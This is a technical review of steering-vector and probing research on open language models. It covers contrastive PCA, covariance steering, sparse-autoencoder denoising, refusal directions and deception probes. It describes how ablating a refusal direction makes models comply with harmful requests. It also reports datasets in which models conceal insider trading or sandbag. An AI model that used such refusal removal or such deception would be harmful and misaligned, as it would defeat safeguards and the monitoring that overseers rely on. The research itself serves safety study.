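| Model | Target prompts alone | Minus contrasting prompts | Minus matched background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |

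The matched background performed best in all three models, although the rates are optimistic because Ye and colleagues kept the best layers and steering strength for each method. Replacing the average of the subtracted activations with their first principal component changed the rates by less than 5 points. The background was matched so closely that a variance-based method could add little.

### How Contrastive Covariance Steering works

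Some behaviours have no such matched prompt. It is hard to remove extraversion from a text while leaving everything else in place. Contrastive Covariance Steering, the method of Xenos and colleagues, instead uses examples of other concepts as the background. It has five steps:

1. Average the activations over each prompt's tokens, then compute the mean activation μ_c for each concept c.
2. Average these means to get the grand mean μ_G, and measure each concept's shift from it, δ_c = μ_c − μ_G.
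3. Compute each concept's scatter, S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ, where Σ_c is the covariance within the concept.
4. Subtract r times the average scatter of the other concepts from the target's scatter, and take the top k eigenvectors of the result.
5. Project the target's shift onto the space that these eigenvectors span, and scale it to length 1.

The last step distinguishes the method from contrastive PCA because it uses the eigenvectors only to filter the mean shift. The number r has the same role as the contrast parameter, and k sets how many directions of the shift to keep. With k = 1, only one direction remains, so the steering vector is the top eigenvector. With k equal to the number of dimensions, the shift is unchanged.

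We add a third axis, format, to the earlier example with topic and behaviour. Suppose there are ten concepts, each with a variance of 25 along topic, 1 along behaviour and 0.1 along format. Nine have the same mean, and the mean of the tenth, the target, differs from theirs by (2, 3, 2). The table shows the steering vector for k = 1.

| Steering vector | Topic | Behaviour | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
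| Mean shift without projection | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Projected, r = 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Projected, r = 2 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

At r = 1 the covariances cancel, so the top eigenvector is the shift and the projection has no effect. At r = 2 the topic component shrinks because the other concepts vary widely in topic. But the format component grows, because the other concepts differ little in format and the method therefore barely penalizes it. Contrastive Covariance Steering can thus remove a nuisance that the other concepts contain, but it may amplify one that only the target has.

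### A planted nuisance

Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by adding a topic bias to the training data for ten AxBench concepts. They grouped the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

With the natural mix, the mean shift without projection scored 0.565. With the skewed mix, its score fell to 0.306 and its cosine with the planted topic direction was 0.849, so it had become mostly a topic vector. Contrastive Covariance Steering scored 0.543 on the skewed data, 88% of its score on the natural mix, and its cosine with the topic direction was only 0.071. Using the topic labels to delete the topic direction from the mean shift raised the skewed-data score from 0.306 to 0.583. The projection achieved about 86% of that improvement without topic labels.

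This is good evidence that the filter can work as intended. But this case resembles the topic axis in the example rather than the format axis, since instructions for the other concepts presumably covered many topics too. A harder test would add a quirk only to the target's examples.

### Results on four benchmarks

The main comparison covered three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and four benchmarks: AxBench, the Big Five personality traits, seven emotions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Contrastive Covariance Steering beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its narrowest win was 83.1 to 82.9 on a 100-point scale, on personality traits in Llama. Its widest wins were on AxBench, where it scored 75% to 151% higher than the difference of means.

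| AxBench score (0 to 2) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Best of the six other methods | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, k = 32 and r = 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, tuned for each concept | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Prompting | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

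Prompting still scored higher on AxBench but lower on the other three benchmarks. The six competing methods did not include a vector trained by gradient descent. In the original AxBench tests, Wu and colleagues jointly trained such a vector to detect and produce a concept. It scored 0.543, also more than twice the score of the difference of means. The two studies used different judges, so their scores are not directly comparable.

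Xenos and colleagues also had 23 people rate 296 responses for ten AxBench concepts, without telling them which method had produced each response. The raters and the automatic judge ranked the study's five methods in the same order. Both gave Contrastive Covariance Steering an average of 1.01 and no other method more than 0.66. On individual responses, the judge's fluency grades agreed only weakly with the raters' (rank correlation 0.19), partly because the raters gave most responses full marks.

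Its advantage also lasted through long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, its share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80%. The share fell from 36% to 10% with the difference of means, often because the model began to repeat itself, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. This test covered only five concepts and 30 conversations per method.

Contrastive Covariance Steering's lead over the best rival method shrinks when responses must be fluent and relevant. Averaged over the three models, it raised AxBench scores by 404% over no steering, while the best rival raised them by 198%. When responses needed fluency and relevance grades of at least 1.4, the gains were 193% and 128%. With a minimum of 1.6, they were 91% and 87%, but only 11 of the 50 concepts still had an acceptable response from every method.

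### How much comes from the covariances

Unlike the difference of means, Contrastive Covariance Steering measures the target's shift from the grand mean and then projects that shift. Xenos and colleagues tested these two changes separately on AxBench. Projection raised the score of an ordinary difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 and the score of the shift from the grand mean by 0.17 to 0.19.

Subtracting those last gains from the tuned scores in the table gives the shift from the grand mean, without any projection, a score of about 0.60 in Llama, 0.68 in Qwen and 0.66 in Gemma. The projected version with k = 32 and r = 1 scored 0.61, 0.67 and 0.70, so with fixed settings the projection added little or nothing to averages alone. Its benefit on AxBench came from choosing k and r separately for each concept, though the projection may matter more when the training data are as skewed as in the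 planted-topic test.

For each concept, the team chose k and r by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, and AxBench has only ten instructions per concept. Across concepts, they chose six different values of k and fourteen of r. The difference of means had only its steering strength to tune, so it had fewer chances to score well by luck. Choosing the settings on one set of instructions and scoring them on another would show how much of the gain is real.

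The chosen values of r also follow no clear pattern. For the concept "specific names and entities", the best r was 10 in Llama, 0 in Qwen and 300 in Gemma. At r = 0 the method ignores the other concepts' scatter, and cross-validation chose this value in 7 of the 36 combinations of model and personality trait or emotion. A researcher steering a new behaviour can't simply reuse a value of r that worked elsewhere.

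### What a safety researcher would lack

None of the four benchmarks tests refusal or strategic deception. TruthfulQA comes closest, but a false answer may reflect a misconception rather than deception. Its score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so it can rise without any gain in truthfulness if the model answers more often. For example, when asked who collects baby teeth from under pillows, unsteered Qwen3-8B replied that it had no comment, which counts as truthful but uninformative. With steering, it answered that the tooth fairy is a myth.

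Refusal also has fewer classes than AxBench, where 50 concepts can serve as backgrounds for one another. A researcher with only refused and answered prompts has two classes, too few for the mean shift to affect the filter at r = 1. The method can still work with two classes. On TruthfulQA, which has only truthful and untruthful examples, it scored 89.3 in Gemma with k = 32 and r = 1, compared with 85.7 for the best competing method.

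More background classes seem to help. Xenos and colleagues tested this on 20 AxBench concepts by varying the number of other concepts in the background. Adding five to ten markedly improved results over a single set of concept-free examples. The score was 0.811 with ten and 0.814 with 20, then declined with 50. For refusal, this suggests collecting examples of several other labelled behaviours, such as apologising, asking for clarification or giving a warning, so that the background contains the polite and cautious wording that often accompanies a refusal.

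### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

Another way to clean a steering vector is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples and set the rest to zero. They then rebuilt the activations and computed the difference between the means of the positive and negative examples.

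The experiments covered six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, using an autoencoder with 131,072 features. The table shows how much steering increased the share of responses with the desired behaviour, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Difference of means | 1,000 features kept | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38 | 46 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
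| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Accepting shutdown | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Average | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |

Denoising with the best setting for each behaviour helped five of the six behaviours and slightly weakened refusal. When all six shared one setting, the average changed by between −0.7 and +3.7 points. Each behaviour had only 50 test prompts, so a single response changes its score by 2 points, and most of these differences come from a few responses.

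There is also a reason to expect little from this kind of filter. Apart from a reconstruction error, which Zhao and colleagues add back, the difference of means is the sum over features of

(average activity in positives − average activity in negatives) × feature direction

Features that don't differ between the classes already contribute nothing to this sum, and dropping the features with the smallest differences removes only small terms. The method can therefore reduce random noise, but it keeps large systematic differences unrelated to the target concept, such as a difference in topic. Contrastive Covariance Steering might remove these because it uses the other concepts to help identify unrelated variation.

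Researchers can also steer with a single feature. This method scored only 0.165 in the original AxBench tests, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results in Gemma-2-9B by choosing features that matched the tags on Stack Exchange posts. For several of the site's forums, these features steered less well than prompting but about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, did in the original tests. Some of the improvement may come from easier targets, because the tags are simpler than AxBench's concepts and prompting also scored higher with them.

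*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a variant that trains the autoencoder on steering vectors instead of ordinary activations. Each steering vector is the difference between a positive activation and a similar negative one, and the features the autoencoder learns are candidate components of these vectors. Steering with one component at a time shows what each one does, which could reveal a topic component that a filter based on average differences would keep.

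## Can contrastive PCA find the directions behind refusal?

In *Skin-Deep*, Lee and colleagues tested ordinary contrastive PCA on refusal. They compared it with plain PCA and with the difference of means, which has been the standard way to find a refusal direction since 2024. Xenos and colleagues did not test Contrastive Covariance Steering on refusal.

### The 2024 refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions. Each difference gave a candidate direction, and they chose one by its effect on refusal on separate validation prompts, not by how well it separated the two kinds of instruction.

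Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the chosen direction lowered the refusal rate in all 13 models. On another benchmark, Qwen 7B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 7% to 79%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each family, so it had not simply damaged the models.

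The harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets, so the direction may also encode differences between the datasets unrelated to harm. To avoid this, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) changes only the phrase that makes each request harmful. The result may not fully apply to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that refusal in one such model depended on both the written reasoning and the direction.

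### The base model as background

*Skin-Deep* uses a chat model's activations as the target and those of its base version, from before it was trained as an assistant, as the background. Both sets of activations come from the same 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions, so contrastive PCA treats a gap between harmful and benign prompts as signal only if the training enlarged it.

Lee and colleagues tried eight values of α from 1 to 1,000 and chose 100, based on how accurately a probe distinguished harmful from benign prompts in a held-out 20% of the data. This choice required labels, and a researcher with labels can also compute a difference of means.

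Lee and colleagues fitted contrastive PCA on half of the prompts and measured the separation on the other half. The average projections of harmful and benign prompts were 3.2 standard deviations apart in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.0 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 2.9 in Gemma-2-9B and 2.7 in Mistral-7B-v0.3. For normally distributed projections, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The smallest gap in a wider check of 14 models was 1.7, or an AUROC of about 0.88. The directions therefore do not just reflect chance variation in a small sample. But Lee and colleagues did not report the same held-out figures for plain PCA or the difference of means, so the results do not show that using background data improved the separation.

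The labels also indicate whether a prompt is harmful, not whether the model refuses it. In the ablation test, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 14 of 100 harmful requests. Because the model refuses few requests of either kind, a direction that separates nearly all harmful requests from benign ones cannot mainly encode whether the model will refuse.

### Ablation in six models

Lee and colleagues then removed one direction at a time while each model responded to 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests refused. An asterisk marks a clear decrease, meaning the 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the interval without ablation.

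| Model | No ablation | Plain PCA | Contrastive PCA | Difference of means | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 2* | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86 | 84 | 86 | 68* | 86 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31 | 8* | 9* | 13* | 28 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22 | 17 | 11 | 6* | 21 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 93 | 96 | 92 | 96 |

The first contrastive component clearly lowered refusal in one of the six models, while plain PCA did so in two and the difference of means in three. On average, refusal fell by 4.8 percentage points with contrastive PCA, 8.2 with plain PCA and 9.7 with the difference of means. Contrastive PCA had no effect on Qwen or Gemma, the two models that refused most often.

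The criterion for a clear decrease is strict, and SOLAR did not meet it even though ablating the contrastive direction reduced refusal from 22% to 11%. An ordinary test of two proportions would give a p-value of about 0.04. This is weak evidence given 18 such comparisons, but it suggests that the count of one model in six slightly understates how well the method works.

Low refusal rates also left little room for a decrease. Mistral-7B-v0.3 refused so rarely that even zero refusals after ablation did not meet the criterion. Llama's rate of 14% is surprisingly low, since *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) reports 97% for the same model on other harmful prompts. The two studies scored refusals differently and may have formatted the prompts differently. Ablating a direction can also make a model refuse more often. In Llama, ablating the fourth component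 of plain PCA raised the refusal rate from 14% to 32%.

### Why separation did not predict the effect

Lee and colleagues measured separation in standard deviations, which does not show the absolute size of the gap. A gap of 0.3 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores the same as a gap of 30 along one with a standard deviation of 10. Ablating the first direction removes a hundredth as much of the difference between harmful and benign prompts as ablating the second, so it may hardly affect later layers.

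A large α favours directions that had little variance before training. At α = 100, a direction whose variance rose from 1 to 81 during training scores 81 − 100 × 1 = −19, while one whose variance rose from 0.01 to 0.25 scores 0.25 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.75. The second direction ranks higher, although its final variance and relative increase are both smaller.

The choice of background may have made this worse. A base model has read a lot of text about crime and violence, so it may already distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. If training taught the chat model to refuse by using that existing distinction, contrastive PCA would discount the direction behind refusal. At α = 100, the gap between harmful and benign prompts must be more than ten times as large in the chat model as in the base model to outweigh the penalty from the base model's gap. Nobody has measured this in the six models,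 but a researcher could check it by reporting the variance and the gap along each direction in both the base and chat versions.

Several directions also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) removed a refusal direction from the activations of four chat models and then fitted a new detector for harmful prompts. The new detector had an AUROC of 0.949 in one model and above 0.99 in the other three. A method that optimizes separation can therefore find a direction that does not affect whether the model refuses.

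A direction that separates prompts better can have a weaker effect on refusal, as the difference between filters and patterns would suggest. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against the removal of refusal, found that Fisher's discriminant separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly but affected refusal less than the difference of means did. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared refusals with wrong answers and found a cosine of only 0.46 between a probe's direction and the difference of means. The difference of means lay almost entirely in the plane of the two components with the most variance, while the probe's direction lay largely outside it.

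### What a stronger ablation shows

Lee and colleagues ablated each direction only at the layer where separation was greatest, so later layers could rebuild the removed component. Arditi and colleagues ablated their direction at every layer and chose it for its effect on refusal. This may explain why the difference of means worked in all 13 of their models but in only three of the six in *Skin-Deep*.

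No direction ablated in *Skin-Deep* brought Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate below 92%. But when Nakamura ablated a single direction across a band of middle layers in the same model, refusal fell from 99% to nearly zero. The high refusal rate after contrastive ablation may therefore reflect a weak intervention as well as a poor direction.

Nakamura also used the base model for comparison, but without contrastive PCA. Nakamura subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's for each of 200 harmful prompts, then found the leading directions of these shifts. Ablating the top three lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 97% to 80% in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating three random directions had little effect.

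A direction's rank did not reliably predict its effect. In Llama, ablating the first direction alone lowered refusal to 84%, but ablating the second left it at 99%. Researchers who use PCA or contrastive PCA should therefore test several components instead of assuming the first matters most.

The leading shift was not the usual refusal direction at first. Its cosine with the difference of means was between 0.18 and 0.39, whether or not the two models received prompts in the same format. Subtracting the average shift on 200 benign prompts raised the cosine to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma. Part of this increase is built into the calculation, because the average corrected shift is

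δ_chat − δ_base

where each δ is that model's difference of means between harmful and benign prompts. The first term is the refusal direction used for the comparison, so the cosine would be high whenever the base model's gap was small.

The correction still matters when comparing a chat model with its base version, because changes that affect all prompts can otherwise hide the change specific to harmful ones. Contrastive PCA in *Skin-Deep* avoids this problem because centring a mixture of harmful and benign prompts removes any shift they share.

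### Predicting which models will lose refusal

Lee and colleagues had a second use for the contrastive direction. Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals, and they wanted to predict which models were vulnerable. Their Geometric Fragility Score multiplies three numbers at each layer and adds up the results:

relative depth × separation × (1 − |cosine with the difference of means|)

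A model scores high if its contrastive direction separates harmful from benign prompts well in late layers but points away from the usual refusal direction.

Seven models were fine-tuned on up to 200 harmless examples and tested on 50 harmful prompts. Five of the models were safe before fine-tuning. After training on 200 examples, four of those five complied with every harmful prompt. Gemma-2-9B, which had the lowest score of the five (1.3), complied with an average of 68% over three runs.

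This is weak evidence for the score. Gemma complied with every prompt after training on 10, 25, 50, 100 or 150 examples, so it differed from the other models only at the last size tested. A score with no predictive value would also have a one-in-five chance of ranking Gemma lowest among the five models.

### Perfect detection without control

The gap between detection and control also appears with methods other than contrastive PCA. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer questions about things that don't exist. They asked Gemma 2-2B 50 such questions, such as what the capital of Norlandia is, and 50 about real things. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe distinguished the two sets perfectly. The difference of means also had an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it to the activations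 made the model refuse less and invent more answers.

The team built a second detector from the model's output weights, which determine how strongly an activation promotes each possible next token. They contrasted the weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with those for confident ones such as "Paris". Steering with the resulting direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% without causing refusals on the real questions. They built a refusal direction in the same way, from words such as "cannot", and its cosine similarity with the second detector was only 0.12. Across four models, the similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

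The word lists can explain most of this small, consistent cosine, which Galeone and colleagues interpret as a sign of the gap between detection and control. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", but they have opposite effects on "It". If all the words had unrelated vectors of equal length, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The failed steering is stronger evidence of the gap than the cosine is.

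One direction both detected and controlled another behaviour. Gemma normally puts a code fence, a pair of formatting marks, around JSON data. A direction taken from the output weights separated fenced from unfenced responses, and adding it removed the fence every time. But a detector computed from activations was nearly perpendicular to that direction. Galeone and colleagues therefore conclude that the angle between a detector and a steering direction cannot predict whether a behaviour is steerable.

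They also turned the second detector 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false refusal in 55 real questions. But they did not test the original detector on these questions. In a pilot with 20 invented names, the original produced 17 refusals and the rotated version 18, so the rotation may have contributed little.

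### Does one direction suffice?

Contrastive PCA returns several components, which would be an advantage if refusal needed more than one. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested whether it does in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They extracted one, two, three or five directions from 200 differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The extraction methods were PCA, singular value decomposition (which does not subtract the mean first) and K-means clustering, whose one-cluster version is the difference of means. They counted an intervention as successful only if it changed the behaviour and left the response coherent.

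One direction was enough to cause or suppress refusals of harmful requests, and adding more helped little. All three methods found a direction that worked in Qwen, but PCA did not find one in Llama, probably because it subtracts the mean shift.

Wang's team also tested refusals that follow from an instruction, by asking harmless questions and telling the models to refuse everything. Ablating the directions for harmful requests had little effect on these refusals. The team then extracted new directions from 200 pairs of refusing and helpful answers to harmless questions, but even five of them did not control refusal reliably. In Llama, ablation did not work in any of four test settings, and in Qwen it made the responses less coherent.

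The two extractions differed in token position as well as type of refusal. The activations for harmful requests came from the end of the prompt, while those for instructed refusals came from the end of a completed answer. Ye and colleagues found that the last token was a poor source of steering vectors when the text included an answer. The failure with five directions may therefore come from where the activations were read rather than from a more complex representation.

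Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar distinction between trained and instructed refusal. After they removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 80% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but with only 23% under the default system prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. They suggest that the model had lost its trained refusal but could still follow an instruction to be careful.

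A model may represent a behaviour with several directions even if steering along one is enough to control it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes that successful steering along a direction for correct answers showed that the direction mattered, but not how many dimensions the mechanism used. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing a probe's direction could change a model's behaviour without erasing the information the probe had detected.

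Different directions can have the same effect on refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared a difference of means with two vectors trained by gradient descent. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections inside the model that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%. A contrastive direction could therefore work well without resembling the difference of means, so ablation is a better test than the angle between them.

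*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that explaining 80% of the variance in activations took substantially more principal components for refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones. This is a reason to test more than one direction for unnecessary refusals, though the extra dimensions could also come from a wider range of topics.

Iterative nullspace projection also finds several directions. It trains a linear classifier, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeats on what remains. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared it with the difference of means in five open chat models. Removing all the classifier directions suppressed refusal less than removing the difference of means did. Moving the activations to the opposite side of the classifiers' boundaries suppressed refusal about as well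 as the difference of means, and most of that effect remained with only the leading directions.

The two interventions may have had different effects because removal left the activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while the second intervention moved them into the opposite cluster. A model may still refuse a request whose activation lies halfway between the clusters, even if a linear classifier can no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

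Lee and colleagues ablated only the first contrastive component, but the next four contain much of the usual refusal direction, the difference of means. In five of eight chat models, the difference of means lay 8 to 17 degrees from the space spanned by the top five components, so that space contained 91% to 98% of its squared length. In the other three models, the angles were 29, 41 and 77 degrees. The first component alone was much further from the difference of means, with an average cosine across layers between 0.10 and 0.33 in the four core models.

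Ablating all five components would probably lower refusal more than ablating only the first. But the whole effect could come from the difference of means within the space they span, and a researcher can compute that difference without a base model. A researcher could show that the background helps only if the five contrastive components outperformed the top five components of plain PCA at the same layers, with α chosen by its effect on refusal on separate validation prompts.

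## Can it help detectors of deception work on new data?

Lies are harder to label than refusals because a reply does not show what the model believes. No published study appears to have applied contrastive PCA to deception, so the reasons to try it come from results with related methods.

### Why lies are hard to label

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as whatever it asserts consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that a prompt that gives a model a reason to lie can also change what the model believes or how it understands the situation.

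In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a MASK prompt that cast it as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Its reply denied the breach but also described the agent's posture and gaze, as a novelist would. MASK would label the reply dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction. In another test, the prompt asked for a single letter and said that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so the answer was unlikely to deceive the user. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to convince otherwise, so its false statements about itself may have reflected a changed belief.

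A direction that separates "deceptive" from "honest" responses in such data could therefore encode fiction or obedience to instructions.

### Probes that fail in new scenarios

Many later studies use the datasets of Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) summarise that work in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* The training data were pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and role-playing scenarios, and the tests included more realistic settings, such as a trading agent that conceals insider trading. The probes did well in several settings but were not robust enough to serve as a defence on their own.

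The table describes four of the datasets and gives their label counts from *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026).

| Dataset | Opportunity to deceive | Honest | Deceptive | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | A simple scenario gives the model a chance to lie | 59 | 172 | 140 |
| Insider Trading Report | A trader decides whether to report its use of inside information | 194 | 61 | 218 |
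| Insider Trading Confirm | After hiding this, the trader must confirm that it used none | 38 | 84 | 29 |
| Sandbagging | Instructions tell the model to do badly on some tasks only | 375 | 246 | 379 |

GPT-4o labeled the responses and classified 38% of them as ambiguous. Yoo and Skapars excluded these, so their results apply to the clearer cases.

A deception probe can score very well on one dataset and poorly on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on instructed deception. Four scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, where, as in the training data, honest and deceptive answers are word-for-word identical and only the system prompt differs. On Roleplaying, where the answers differ, the best probe scored 0.706. The original probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with Llama-3.3-70B, so model size may explain part of the gap, but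 the probes may also have learned to recognise a deceptive instruction.

Al Zami and colleagues found a clearer case of a direction that tracks a surface feature. In one dataset from the benchmark Liars' Bench, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though it has been shown to know it. A direction built from role-played characters who feign ignorance flagged 88% of these lies in Llama-3.3-70B. It also flagged 95% of honest statements of ignorance, so it detected denials of knowledge whether or not they were lies.

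A general direction may exist even when probes fail to transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well from one kind to another, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, using a direction that the narrower training sets had not singled out.

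Ying's team could explain almost all the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98) with a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test data:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

The ordinary cosine between probe directions explained 56%. The weighted version equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so disagreement along directions in which those data hardly vary has little effect on it. Because w_B is a probe trained on the new dataset's labels, the formula can't be used to predict transfer to a kind of lie that nobody has labelled.

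### The components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars asked whether a probe would transfer better if it could use only some of the directions in the activations. They recorded activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged them over each response and scaled every coordinate to a variance of 1. They then ran PCA on the Roleplaying data and kept the first 100 components.

A probe trained on Roleplaying with all 4,096 coordinates scored 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, but only 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. The 100 components contained the information needed to do better, because probes restricted to them but trained on the new datasets' labels scored 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869.

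The researchers then searched for a better subset of components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights came from Roleplaying, and they used the new labels only to choose which components it could use. The search stopped after an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The table shows the two datasets with room for improvement.

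| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Roleplaying, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing the same number of components by variance did much worse on both datasets. The searches on the full datasets selected none of the first five components, and the median rank of the selected components was 62 for Insider Trading Report and 46 for Sandbagging. Choosing the components that the Roleplaying probe weighted most heavily did no better than using all coordinates. The nine it weighted most heavily were all among the first 12 components, so the probe relied on high-variance directions that did not transfer.

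The useful subspace therefore exists, but variance does not identify it, and it differs between datasets. Only five components appeared in more than one of the three selections, and random selections of the same sizes would share about four. Because there are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose 15 components from 100, the choice can carry a lot of information from the new labels. The result shows that Roleplaying weights can work in each new setting, but it does not show that one set of deception components works in all of them.

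Selecting components by their descriptions needed no new labels. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight Roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received a 6, the highest rating given, in two separate runs. This closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the label-guided search on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. One of the selected components contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, which could occur in many kinds of deception. However, the study used only one model and one training dataset.

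Contrastive PCA could in principle favour a component ranked 62nd by ordinary PCA, but Yoo and Skapars did not test it. Their results are a reason not to reduce activations to 50 components first, a common remedy for small samples, because that step would have discarded 8 of the 13 components selected on the full Insider Trading Report dataset.

### When PCA does find deception

PCA works better if the experiment has already removed most variation unrelated to deception. Mahadik and Skapars had Llama-3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, along with its default assistant role. Every character answered the same ten questions under two versions of its instructions. The researchers averaged each character's activations and ran PCA on the 16 averages. The first component separated the deceptive characters from the honest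 ones. Probes restricted to the first three components transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets.

Every character got the same questions, so the topics of the questions affected all the averages alike, and centring removed most of that effect. Demixed PCA needs the same kind of crossed design. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect with factual statements in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*. Two principal components separated true statements from false ones when all the statements followed a template about cities and countries, but not when the statements covered many topics in varied wording.

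The character components lost their advantage over ordinary probes in a larger model. When Al Zami and colleagues repeated the method on Llama-3.3-70B, probes on the first three components averaged an AUROC of 0.639 on datasets they had not been trained on, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. The difference of means between deceptive and honest characters scored 0.832, and adding ten characters who either knew or did not know an answer raised this to 0.916. This extended version failed on Qwen2.5-72B, where it scored 0.453 and ordinary probes scored 0.559.

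### Contrast-Consistent Search

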